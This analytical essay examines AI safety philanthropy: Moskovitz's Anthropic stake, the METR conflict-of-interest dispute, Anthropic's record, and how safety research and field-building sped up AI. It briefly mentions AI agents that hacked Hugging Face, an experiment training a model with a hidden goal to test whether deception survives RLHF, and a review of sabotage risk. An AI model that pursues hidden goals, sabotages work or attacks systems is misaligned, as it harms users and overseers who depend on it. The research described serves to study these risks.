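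Because of the transfer, Moskovitz and Tuna will not profit personally when the nonprofit sells the shares. Some conflict remains, because the nonprofit will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, and the couple presumably care how much it can give. Naming the nonprofit would have helped dispel the perception of a conflict, because people could then check whether it also pays organisations that assess Anthropic.

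When Anthropic went public, Moskovitz distanced himself from the company. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," he told the New York Times. He added that AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and its competitors should slow down. A statement made five years after the investment is weak evidence of his motive, and even weaker evidence of the investment's results. But a slowdown could well reduce the value of shares his own nonprofit holds, so the statement is unlikely to be salesmanship.

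An outside shareholder who wants Anthropic to slow down has little power to make that happen. Anthropic's seven founders together control a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on key matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Outside shareholders can complain or sell their shares, but they cannot outvote the founders.

### The allegation about METR

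The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests advanced AI systems and studies whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. In September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and proposed that each leading company give evaluators such as METR the kind of access its employees have. Two days later Bass (2026), a Substack writer, alleged in a post on X that METR could not judge Anthropic independently because METR's funding depended on Anthropic's share price. He called for a congressional investigation.

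According to Bass, Moskovitz put his Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, where they now make up most of the portfolio, and Good Ventures is by far the largest funder of a network of safety organisations that includes METR. Bass argued that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic, because much of that money would disappear if Anthropic failed. Bass added that the same money pays for journalism about the dangers of AI, through the Tarbell Center, and that alarm about AI creates demand for evaluators like METR. Bass concluded that "the evaluator is on Anthropic's payroll". Protos, which reported the allegation, said it had not evaluated whether it was true.

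Moskovitz replied that the shares were in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to Coefficient Giving itself. A commenter quoted by Protos still objected, pointing to Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei. A stronger objection is that Coefficient Giving recommends almost all of the couple's grants, so it can influence who gets the money without owning the shares. Neither Moskovitz's reply nor Berger's addresses Bass's main point, which was about who depends on the shares.

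METR says that it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations made by their employees or at their direction. It also says in its conflict-of-interest policy that it has never received payment for an assessment that identifies a company. However, it does use extensive free access to the companies' models.

METR also lists its main supporters, which include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Audacious Project (a funding initiative based at TED), but not Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving. The list ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, which combine money from several donors, so some of the couple's money could still reach METR indirectly. Even so, Bass needed to show that METR depends on Good Ventures, and the list doesn't support that. METR announced $71 million in new commitments over six months in 2026, so losing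 one donor might not threaten it.

Bass's figures are also shaky. He got his value of more than $7.7 billion by multiplying Forbes's upper limit for the stake by the May valuation, so he presented a maximum as a minimum. The public figures also don't show that Anthropic shares made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. Forbes put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion in November 2025. If that total included the shares, and they rose from $500 million to $7.7 billion while everything else stayed the same, they would make up about 45% of the portfolio. They could have passed half at the flotation price.

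Bass's claim about the Tarbell Center is better supported. Coefficient Giving's archive records two awards totalling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient Giving supplied most of its funding as of 2025, though it says donors do not control its reporting. But Bass also claimed that alarm about AI benefits Anthropic, and cited Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned with a public warning that AI could end humanity. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and on the day Anthropic went public he spoke at a protest outside its headquarters. He gave up a large sum to criticise the company, which is hard to reconcile with a scheme to raise its value.

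Bass's complaint would be stronger if it were about investors other than Moskovitz, whose tie to METR remains unproven. METR's list of supporters includes Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric Schmidt and his wife, and recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs Tallinn's money. Schmidt and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic in 2021. METR's list doesn't show whether either still has shares or how much of METR's budget they provide.

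Disclosure rules do little to settle such questions. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found that the standard an association of evaluators wrote for its members lets their donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Its check on employment also misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also argued that an evaluator may go easy on a company for fear of not being invited back. A rule about money cannot fix that problem, because even an evaluator with no ties to any investor would have the same fear.

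Personal ties may matter more than the donations. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but the disclosure does not remove the conflict of interest. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties to a client would generally have to withdraw from the audit, and that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

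Anthropic has since given METR more freedom. In October it gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The employees may publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic can remove some material, such as customer data and details of how its models are built.

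Bass's phrase about the payroll would better describe Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic is paying Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government funding would be better. A philanthropist who pays for evaluations can therefore reduce a conflict of interest, as long as they do not own Anthropic shares.

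Coefficient Giving does openly fund one organisation that assesses AI companies. It helped Redwood Research get started and still funds it, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. OpenAI brought Redwood in after a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for software developers, in July 2026. The conflict could work the other way here, because the couple's nonprofit owns shares in OpenAI's main competitor and might gain if Redwood's findings hurt OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the shares affected Redwood's work, but readers of its findings should know about them.

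On 5 November, two weeks before the flotation and while Amodei was urging the industry to slow down, METR reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic might have preferred not to see that finding. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic had invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that METR had complete independence and that many of its conclusions matched his own. He also said that Anthropic had redacted a lot, partly to avoid showing other companies how to go faster.

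The report is only moderate evidence against the claim that METR cannot criticise Anthropic, because a company about to sell shares may not mind investors hearing that its research has doubled in speed. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. A finding that should delay a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence.

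### What Anthropic did with its position

Helping to start Anthropic might have been a mistake even if no grantmaker or evaluator had a conflict of interest, depending on whether Anthropic makes the world safer.

Anthropic's founders originally argued that nobody can study the dangers of the most advanced models without building them. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* describes an example from 2023. Anthropic researchers were planning to train a version of Claude to be helpful and harmless, but also to pursue a goal hidden from users, which was to say "paperclip" as often as possible. They would then use the standard method of training the model on people's ratings of its answers, and see whether the hidden goal survived. If it did, developers could not trust the method to remove deception. A university might attempt the same experiment with a small model,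 but the result might not apply to the most capable ones.

Anthropic has also let outsiders check some of its safety claims. In 2025 it argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotaging people's work in ways that could lead to catastrophe. It gave METR drafts of the argument, including an unredacted one, for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic was also an early adopter of policies that tie a company's safeguards to what its models can do. METR, which helped develop the idea, says many AI developers now have such policies.

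Some of Anthropic's choices have been expensive. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz discusses those that Dario Amodei listed in October 2026 when answering a critic, including supporting California's AI safety law SB 53, delaying the release of the powerful Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and clashing with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices came at substantial cost, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic into several of them. A company that cared only about profit would probably not have made all of them.

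The critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, gave his own list, which included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI laws. He also mentioned the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026. It dropped a commitment in earlier versions to slow down or stop if Anthropic could not show that the risks were acceptable, whatever other companies did. Anthropic argued that stopping alone would let less careful companies take the lead.

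Much of Anthropic's claim to do good rests on the example it sets for other companies. A spokesman told Nolan that Anthropic has sought a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. Its promise to stop even if competitors did not was the hardest part of its policy to keep, and so the best evidence that it would put safety ahead of its competitive position. Now that the promise is gone, competitors can copy the policy without committing to much.

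Anthropic has also moved away from its early position on competition. In 2022 Dario Amodei said that Anthropic should build models close to the state of the art, because safety research needed them, but should not race ahead of other companies. By 2026, according to Calvin's list, Anthropic was saying that "you can't do safety from second place". When Anthropic went public, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators regardless of what other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

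METR compared Anthropic with itself a year earlier and attributed most of the gain to help from AI, which other companies can use too, so its finding doesn't show how much Anthropic has sped up the industry. McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Still, a company that develops AI twice as fast leaves everyone else less time to prepare, unless it uses the time it gains to work on safety. Amodei told CNBC that Anthropic does this, comparing it to a car that could go 200 miles an hour but drives at 90. In his comparison the car used to drive at 60, so Anthropic would still be developing AI faster than before.

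Many people who once sympathised with Anthropic no longer do. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that safety advocates encouraged engineers to join and "allied billionaires invested". It argues that Anthropic then moved from cautious research to selling models to Amazon and the military. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day it went public. Their change of view is informative because many of them had wanted Anthropic to succeed. But they are judging the same public record as everyone else, and people who expect AI to be catastrophic may well be angriest at the company that promised to prevent it.

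Anthropic's 2021 investors had a reasonable case that they were backing a safer alternative, and the company has done safety work that a typical AI company might not have. But their case depended on Anthropic staying close behind the leaders and being willing to stop, and by late 2026 neither condition held. The largest unknown is what Anthropic's founders would have done if they hadn't started it. Had they stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it safer or just helped it move faster. On this evidence, nobody can be confident whether Anthropic has been good or bad overall, though the case that it has been good is weaker than it was in 2021.

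### How far the investment bears on grants

A cap on the share of Moskovitz's giving that went to AI would not have prevented his investment in Anthropic, because buying shares in a company doesn't count as giving. A donor who fears repeating his experience needs a rule about investing in AI companies.

The investment is some evidence about his judgement. He and Open Philanthropy twice supported people who were building advanced AI and seemed to care about safety, hoping to improve the outcome, and both companies are now leading competitors in the industry. That track record should make a donor more sceptical of the next proposal to support a careful AI company. It is much weaker evidence about grants to study AI policy or train evaluators, because those grants do not help to create a competitor. Two companies are also a small sample, and the cases are not independent, because the founders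 of the second had worked at the first.

An investment, unlike a grant, can also return money. After the flotation, when Anthropic's value fell towards $1 trillion, the couple's shares were worth between $1.3 billion and $8 billion on the estimates above. They gave more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, and at that rate the shares would fund about two to thirteen more years of giving. If much of the money went to malaria prevention, it could save a great many lives. Someone who thinks that Anthropic has made extinction even slightly more likely will not think this giving makes up for the risk. But anyone adding up the effects of the investment has to include the giving, as well as the profit that the same money could have earned elsewhere.

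Shares in Anthropic could most directly lead a funder to make harmful grants by biasing its judgement. The funder might favour organisations whose work Anthropic can use, avoid those that want governments to stop the company, and believe that its grants were good. Outsiders could look for this bias by comparing how much Coefficient Giving gives to groups that seek binding limits on AI companies with how much it gives to groups whose work relies on the companies' cooperation. Giving more to the second kind would not prove bias, since Coefficient Giving might simply think those groups more effective. A gap that widened as the shares rose in value would be more suspicious. A cap on AI grants would do little to reduce the bias, because the same people would still choose the grants.

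## How safety ideas, staff and research can speed up AI

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic each put money into a company that was building advanced AI. Most AI safety grants don't fund such companies, but they can still speed up AI if those companies use ideas or research that the grants paid for, or hire people the grants helped train. These indirect effects may matter more than the money, since a lab can usually find another investor more easily than an idea or a researcher that nobody else has.

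The most detailed account of how safety work has sped up AI is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, argues that people who saw themselves as alignment researchers did much to advance capabilities at both companies and at Anthropic. He relies partly on memory and on what colleagues have told him. He says he is not confident that the acceleration was bad for the world, so his history is much stronger evidence that safety work sped up AI than that it did net harm.

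### Ideas and introductions

A donor who pays for books, conferences or online forums about the dangers of advanced AI also spreads the belief that advanced AI is possible. Some people who come to believe this may decide to build advanced AI themselves, before someone careless does. The same conferences and forums can introduce them to colleagues and investors.

Worry about AI risk helped to create both DeepMind and OpenAI. According to Ngo, Shane Legg was an early member of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, and gave talks about the danger before he co-founded DeepMind. By the usual account, Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis met Peter Thiel, their first major investor, through a conference that Eliezer Yudkowsky's research institute organised. Yudkowsky is probably the best-known writer on the risk of extinction from AI. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Musk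 and Altman started OpenAI the next year partly because they did not trust Google to control such a technology.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2023 that ideas from AI alignment and related movements had played "a pretty substantial role" in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He thought he would prefer a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain. The economist Tyler Cowen, who quoted him in Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023), agreed about the influence but was more cheerful about it. Cowen added that nobody can separate interest in funding AI safety from AI progress, because without progress there would be no real interest in safety. That shows only that progress leads to safety funding, but the argument for a cap depends on the reverse.

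A defender can reply, as Hoffman's critics did, that other companies were already doing a great deal of AI research. One of Ngo's readers thought that without anyone who worried about extinction, progress would have been slower and less focused. But the reader also thought that the people in charge would then have had no record of taking the danger seriously, and campaigners would have looked like total outsiders. This is persuasive about AI in general, but less so about the attempt to build AI that can do everything a person can, which few researchers then took seriously. Ngo recalls that even at DeepMind in 2018, the two teams Legg had founded were unusual in taking it seriously, and both found it hard to recruit.

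Believing in advanced AI did not guarantee progress towards it. One of Legg's teams, a secretive group that some colleagues nicknamed the "danger team", tried to train AI in a huge simulated world where virtual creatures would hunt and eat each other. Ngo does not think anything came of it.

DeepMind and OpenAI both existed before Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, so their founding is evidence of harm from spreading safety ideas more than from any grant discussed so far. A new convert who started a lab today would also speed up AI less, because several rich companies are already competing. But people still propose new projects based on the same reasoning. Ngo says that several people who work on AI governance have told him they are considering a Europe-wide AI project because they like European values. He also cites Situational Awareness, the investment fund of the former OpenAI safety researcher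 Leopold Aschenbrenner, which recently invested $400 million to relieve a bottleneck in chip production. When another reader objected that the fund's staff are not really "AI safety people", Ngo answered that Aschenbrenner had clearly been part of the safety camp while at OpenAI.

### Staff

Donors also pay for courses, fellowships and career advice that lead people to work on AI safety. Some of those people take jobs at frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models. They may then speed up AI, either because their safety work makes the models more useful or because they come to think that building better models is a way to make AI safer.

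Dario Amodei's time at OpenAI is the best-known example. He led the work on GPT-3 and wanted to train it on all 10,000 chips of a new supercomputer from Microsoft. Many of his colleagues doubted that this would work, and some preferred to increase model size more gradually, according to a passage from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* quoted in henryaj's *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI* (2026). Amodei told Hao in 2019 that OpenAI needed a language model strong enough to talk meaningfully with people about human values, an early form of the argument that he and his co-founders later made for Anthropic. As Ngo understands it, Amodei also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

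Geoffrey Irving's move from OpenAI to DeepMind is a clearer case, because DeepMind had been taking a different approach. Its most senior researchers thought AI would need some kind of body, real or virtual, to become generally intelligent, and they paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models. Irving could not reveal that OpenAI had already built models more than ten times larger than the one it had released, but he urged his new colleagues to catch up. Sebastian Mallaby writes in *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". In 2020 Irving and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. DeepMind would surely have noticed GPT-3 when it came out that year, so Irving may have saved it months rather than years.

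Safety-minded staff took different positions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had also advised Open Philanthropy, told Ngo that he had not supported making GPT-2 larger. Ngo criticised Amodei for publishing OpenAI's findings on how predictably models improve with size. Their publication persuaded many other researchers that making models larger would work. Ngo withdrew the criticism after readers told him that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months and that Amodei had reportedly opposed publishing it.

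Although nothing in these accounts suggests that a grant sent Amodei or Irving to OpenAI, they show how much a few people can do there. A donor who pays for training programmes therefore needs to know where the graduates go. GovAI, which trains people in AI governance, had a record 74 people in its three-month fellowships in 2025. Its annual report for that year lists Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute among the places its alumni went. A donor can't tell from that list how many went to labs, or whether those people are writing safety policy or helping to build the next model.

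Field-building, which means spending on people, training, ideas and institutions rather than particular research, seems to change careers. *Building the field of AI safety* reports that the number of people working full time to reduce the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over 1,000 in 2025. In a Coefficient Giving survey of several hundred people in the field, over 60% said that a specific field-building project was one of the most important influences on their path, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. The survey could not count people whom such projects drew towards AI and who then left safety for capabilities work. Anyone who credits the projects with safety careers should also hold them partly responsible for these moves to capabilities.

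Defenders of training programmes often answer by comparing the sizes of the two fields. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, and a programme adds 500 to each. There are now seven capabilities researchers for every safety researcher instead of ten. If each kind of progress is proportional to the number of people working on it, AI reaches any given level of capability about 5% sooner, but safety researchers get 43% more work done by then. The programme would reduce the amount of safety work done by then only if the 500 who went into capabilities achieved more than 5,000 ordinary researchers would.

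This could happen if Ngo is right that people who think clearly enough to take alignment seriously can advance capabilities by orders of magnitude more than equally clever researchers who don't. That might be true of Amodei, but it is hard to believe of the typical graduate of a three-month fellowship. The calculation also assumes that the world needs more safety research. If governments mainly need time to prepare, extra researchers don't make up for a 5% speed-up.

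Sending people to labs so that they can influence decisions is harder to defend. Sam Marks, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, disagrees with much of Ngo's history, but he wrote in reply to it that employees' political leverage is currently a weak reason to work at a lab. He expects that leverage to shrink quickly as AI takes over more of the research. He suggested working at independent organisations such as METR and Redwood Research, at government institutes, or on the safety teams at AI companies. He thought speeding up a favourite company was very unlikely to be anyone's best way to improve the world. His doubts carry some weight because he works for a company that recruits many people who hope to influence its decisions.

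Working at a lab can enable people to do good after they leave. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and became a prominent critic of it, and people listen to Ngo partly because he worked there too. But Ngo says he did not plan this when he joined, and that most alignment researchers at OpenAI became worse at dealing with pressure and manipulation while there. A donor would be unwise to pay for people to join labs in the hope that they will later resign and speak out.

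### Research with two uses

Critics of safety research most often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains an AI system on people's judgements of what it produces. For a language model, it works roughly as follows:

1. The model, which has so far learned mainly to predict text, writes several answers to the same request.
2. People compare the answers and say which they prefer.
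3. Developers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score. If two answers score *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the predictions fit people's actual choices as well as possible.
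4. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the model strays too far from its original behaviour, because it may otherwise drift towards odd answers that the reward model happens to overrate.

The reward model lets developers use a limited number of human judgements to guide training on far more answers than people could read. It also lets them train a model to do something they can recognise but can't easily define, such as being helpful.

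Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 because he thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people judge its actions and train it on their judgements. He expected the simple version to fail eventually, because people can't always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a dangerous system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. But the improvements he had in mind, such as having AI systems help people judge or having the systems argue with each other in front of human judges, needed the same techniques. Most researchers he talked to thought that training on costly human judgements was impractical, so he wanted to show that it worked.

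Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked well enough to help turn language models into products. OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT to follow instructions and WebGPT to answer questions by browsing the internet. Ngo recalls that John Schulman, who worked on WebGPT, justified it as alignment research by arguing that a model that can look things up will be more honest. Several alignment researchers joined him. A researcher who was around that team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because WebGPT already had the question-and-answer format and the training on human feedback.

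After ChatGPT's success, Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He said RLHF was not very important commercially, since training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well, and that others would have developed it anyway as models improved. In a footnote added later, he guessed that his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. He thought the benefit was that researchers had learned how to put alignment ideas into practice and could start studying harder problems.

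Habryka disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and had therefore caused much of the investment that followed ChatGPT. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal, and that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. He thought a version trained only on good examples of dialogue would have had much the same effect.

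The evidence does not fully support either of them. Christiano pointed to two earlier OpenAI models, of which the one trained with RLHF in the narrow sense was only modestly better. But as another commenter noted, OpenAI had trained the weaker model on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, so both models depended on human ratings. Habryka cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was so erratic and hostile in early 2023 that he called it economically unviable. But he relied on another writer's guess that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and the two chatbots may have differed in other ways.

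Ngo also cites OpenAI's finding that raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. He assumes that this GPT-3 model had itself been trained on good examples. If it was the original GPT-3, the finding is little evidence for or against Christiano's claim. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, also warned that OpenAI had trained InstructGPT to please the same raters, which probably exaggerated its advantage.

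Hassabis's testimony is more useful because he had no reason to defend or attack Christiano. When Irving's team at DeepMind tried RLHF on a model called Sparrow, Hassabis expected it to be too simple to work. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." So human ratings probably helped make ChatGPT a product, though the exact method of learning from them may have mattered less.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI needed safety researchers to develop the method in time for ChatGPT. Christiano cited Schulman's team as evidence that someone else would have developed it, but Habryka objected that Schulman was himself partly motivated by safety. Ngo makes the same point about the whole industry. The teams that built chatbots with RLHF at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all included people who described the work as alignment research, and each team could say that another would do it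 if they didn't. If all of these people had held back, RLHF might have arrived later. It would very likely still have arrived eventually, because commercial researchers would have wanted a chatbot that followed instructions.

Christiano's other argument concerns an overhang, a stock of easy improvements that nobody has yet made. If safety researchers avoid making AI more useful, he argued, people will underestimate it for longer, and progress will be faster and more abrupt when they realise their mistake. Ngo thinks this reasoning can justify almost anything. People have used it to defend faster work on algorithms, larger investments and better public understanding of AI, each time assuming that something else would limit progress later. He remembers Altman arguing that fast research would use up spare computing power while it was still scarce, but Altman later planned to raise enormous sums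 for new chip factories.

A commenter defended a more careful version of this argument. The commenter agreed that early work brings advanced AI closer, but said it also means that AI reaches the dangerous stage when there are fewer chips to run it on. Progress through that stage would therefore be slower, which would help if most useful safety work and regulation will happen during it. The argument depends on early progress not attracting much more money for chips. ChatGPT attracted a great deal, so the argument looks weak in this case.

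Marks offered a stronger defence of the research. Many of the most obvious faults in AI products, such as a model ignoring its instructions, are alignment problems, so research that reduces them almost inevitably makes the products more valuable. This alone doesn't show that the research was a mistake. Marks argued that today's models do much less damage than they could, mostly because they refrain from it. They also tend to write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can monitor. He thought Ngo had assumed that such benefits were close to zero. Ngo answered that the field had mostly been lucky, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

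The case for philanthropy is weaker when companies would do the research anyway. Coefficient Giving's point about weak commercial incentives does not apply to RLHF, which companies had a strong commercial reason to develop. One of Ngo's readers argued that companies will fix the problems they can see, and that fixing them early gains no time. On this view, donors do more good by paying for work on problems that companies don't yet notice. Another reader replied that a problem can be obvious enough for a company to work on but not obvious enough for governments to insist on a solution.

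In the same discussion, a researcher who had studied the overlap reported that about half of the safety benchmarks (standard tests) his team examined were highly correlated with general capabilities. More capable models tended to score as safer on these benchmarks. This suggests that companies will improve their scores by building better models, whether or not a donor pays for the work, but it doesn't prove that working on such a benchmark speeds up AI.

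Donors may also be favoring researchers who publish ideas that speed up AI over those who hold them back. Jan Kulveit, who works with an AI research group in Prague, recalled that in early 2023 the group saw easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write down intermediate steps. It didn't publish these ideas, and over the next two years it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Kulveit thinks the group would have grown faster and become better known if it had pursued them. Its funding has since improved, but any group that withholds research faces the same problem, because funders can't easily verify what it held back.

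### Legitimacy

When respected safety researchers join a lab or a well-known safety funder supports it, the lab gains a better reputation as well as labour. People who are worried about AI may become more willing to work there, and investors, journalists and officials may be less likely to think the lab is reckless. The lab can then grow faster.

The most direct evidence is a comment on Ngo's history by someone who worked in communications and policy at DeepMind from 2018. The commenter recalled that researchers were advised to answer questions about extinction risk by saying that such alarm came from science fiction and that DeepMind's AI would be safe by design because a team of experts was working on it. They were then to turn to benefits such as better medicine. If this recollection is right, DeepMind used its safety team to reassure the public about a danger that members of the team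 took seriously. The commenter blamed middle managers rather than DeepMind's leaders, and said that changing the guidance took months of internal argument and that safety researchers who joined later helped to improve matters.

OpenAI benefited when safety researchers didn't criticize it publicly, as well as when they praised it. Ngo says that when Christiano's predictions about AI came true, people took this as support for OpenAI's strategy, although Christiano disagreed with parts of it. Ngo found no public criticism of OpenAI that Christiano made while working there, only an endorsement of its safety team. Ngo also criticizes himself for once voting down a post about the alignment community's relationship with AI companies, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI.

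A researcher can reasonably say that few employees criticise their employer in public, and that those who do may lose the chance to influence it. A foundation that supports a lab has less excuse, because it can publish its criticisms without risking its income. If it stays silent to keep a seat on the lab's board, it gives up some of the independence that made its support valuable.

There is less evidence that safety endorsements have helped labs to avoid regulation. A government might think a law is unnecessary if a company employs respected researchers and has a voluntary safety policy. But warnings from the labs' own leaders have helped people who want strict rules. One of Ngo's readers observed that labs have helped the campaign to pause AI a good deal by talking openly about the risk of extinction.

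### The dispute over field-building

In March 2026, a member of Coefficient Giving's staff published *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The essay argued that many people now taking jobs at safety organisations, such as Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic's safety teams, would do more good by starting or joining projects that bring others into the field. Its main reason was that one person doing this can lead several others to work on AI risk.

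One commenter said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of earlier efforts to build up the AI safety field. The commenter was not sure that the three companies should be counted as results of field-building, but thought that if they are, it has probably done much more harm than good so far.

Habryka accepted that this was quite plausible but did not think it obvious. He argued that anyone who blames field-building for the labs must count its benefits just as broadly. People who worried about AI early now have a long public record of taking the problem seriously for altruistic reasons, and others turn to them to understand what is happening. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI. Another participant agreed, and believed that without the movement the world would be facing the same dangers with less understanding of them. That participant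 also expected future field-building to speed up AI much less than it had before, because so many other people now fund AI.

Habryka is right that a critic who traces an online forum's influence on a trillion-dollar company must, to be consistent, also trace its influence on the people trying to regulate that company. But counting such indirect effects on both sides produces two very large and uncertain numbers, and the difference between them could easily be positive or negative. It also does little to help a donor judge the next grant, because DeepMind has already been founded and the safety movement already exists.

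Habryka's more practical suggestion was to stop judging field-building as a whole, because he thinks some of it is predictably very good and some predictably very bad. As a rough test, he asked whether a project mostly moves people into places that reward them for building more powerful AI or gaining power themselves, or into places that reward them for helping others understand the situation accurately. By this test, two fellowships with the same syllabus could deserve opposite funding decisions if their graduates take different kinds of jobs.

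### Which grants are most likely to speed AI up

The table ranks kinds of grant from most to least exposed to these effects. The ranking is a judgement based on the cases above, since nobody has measured the effects for each kind of grant.

| Kind of grant | How it could speed AI up | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| General support for a company that builds advanced AI | Pays for research, helps it recruit and improves its reputation | Very high |
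| Research that makes current models more useful or helps them do research | Companies can use the results in products or to build the next model | High |
| Training and career advice that often lead to jobs at labs | Supplies skilled staff and suggests that the labs are good places to work | High for capabilities jobs, moderate for safety teams |
| Persuading a wide audience that powerful AI is coming soon | May inspire founders, investors or governments that want to build it first | Moderate |
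| Independent testing of AI models | Good results can reassure customers and officials, and bad ones show a company what to fix | Low to moderate |
| Basic research on how models work and why they fail | Someone may find a commercial use for a discovery | Low to moderate |
| Work on binding limits and public scrutiny of AI companies | A badly designed limit may help one developer pull ahead | Low |

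A donor would have to weigh exposure against benefits, since research high in the table could still be worth funding if it made AI much safer, and a grant near the bottom could achieve nothing. The order is also an average, so the donor would have to look at the particular project. For example, Ngo mentions safety advocates in Washington who have tried to make it easier for AI researchers to get American visas. This policy work could increase the supply of capabilities researchers far more than a typical fellowship does.

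Kinds of safety research that look alike can differ in how likely they are to speed up AI. Ngo admires early work at Anthropic on how the parts of a model produce its behaviour, and research elsewhere into why models behave in surprising ways. He worries about attempts to automate alignment research, because an AI system that is good at it is likely to be good at capabilities research too. He also thinks methods for checking work that people find hard to judge could remove the next big obstacle to more capable AI. Marks, who works on such methods, thinks it would be bad science to avoid a question merely because the answer might be useful to a company. He often expects his research to benefit all developers, not just his employer, but he publishes less of it than he used to, partly because some of it makes models more commercially valuable.

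Even the grants at the bottom of the table carry some risk. Cowen predicted in 2023 that talk of catastrophe would give national security officials more influence over AI, and he doubted that people who worry about extinction would like the result. Ngo admires the campaign to pause AI, but he can easily imagine politicians passing a law in the campaign's name that in practice lets only the president's favourite lab go ahead.

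## Estimating whether a grant did more harm than good

Nobody can observe how a grant changed the chance of an AI catastrophe, but a donor can break the question into parts and see which of them decide the answer. For a grant that may both improve safety and speed up AI, the calculation is:

Net effect = S − A × h

S is how many percentage points the grant took off the probability of catastrophe through its influence on safety. A is how many months the grant brought advanced AI forward, and h is how many percentage points of risk each lost month of preparation adds. If S − A × h is positive, the grant did more good than harm.

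If the grant went to an AI lab, A has three parts:

A = f × r × M

Here f is the grant's share of the lab's resources, r is the part of the grant that nobody else would have supplied, and M is the number of months by which the lab as a whole moved AI forward. A donor could proceed as follows:

1. Take f from the lab's accounts for the years in which it spent the grant.
2. List what the lab might have done without the money, give each possibility a probability, and average them to get r.
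3. Estimate M by asking when other labs would have made the same advances.
4. Estimate S, leaving out any safety improvements that would have happened anyway.
5. Choose a value for h, work out the net effect, and see how far each input would have to move to change the sign.

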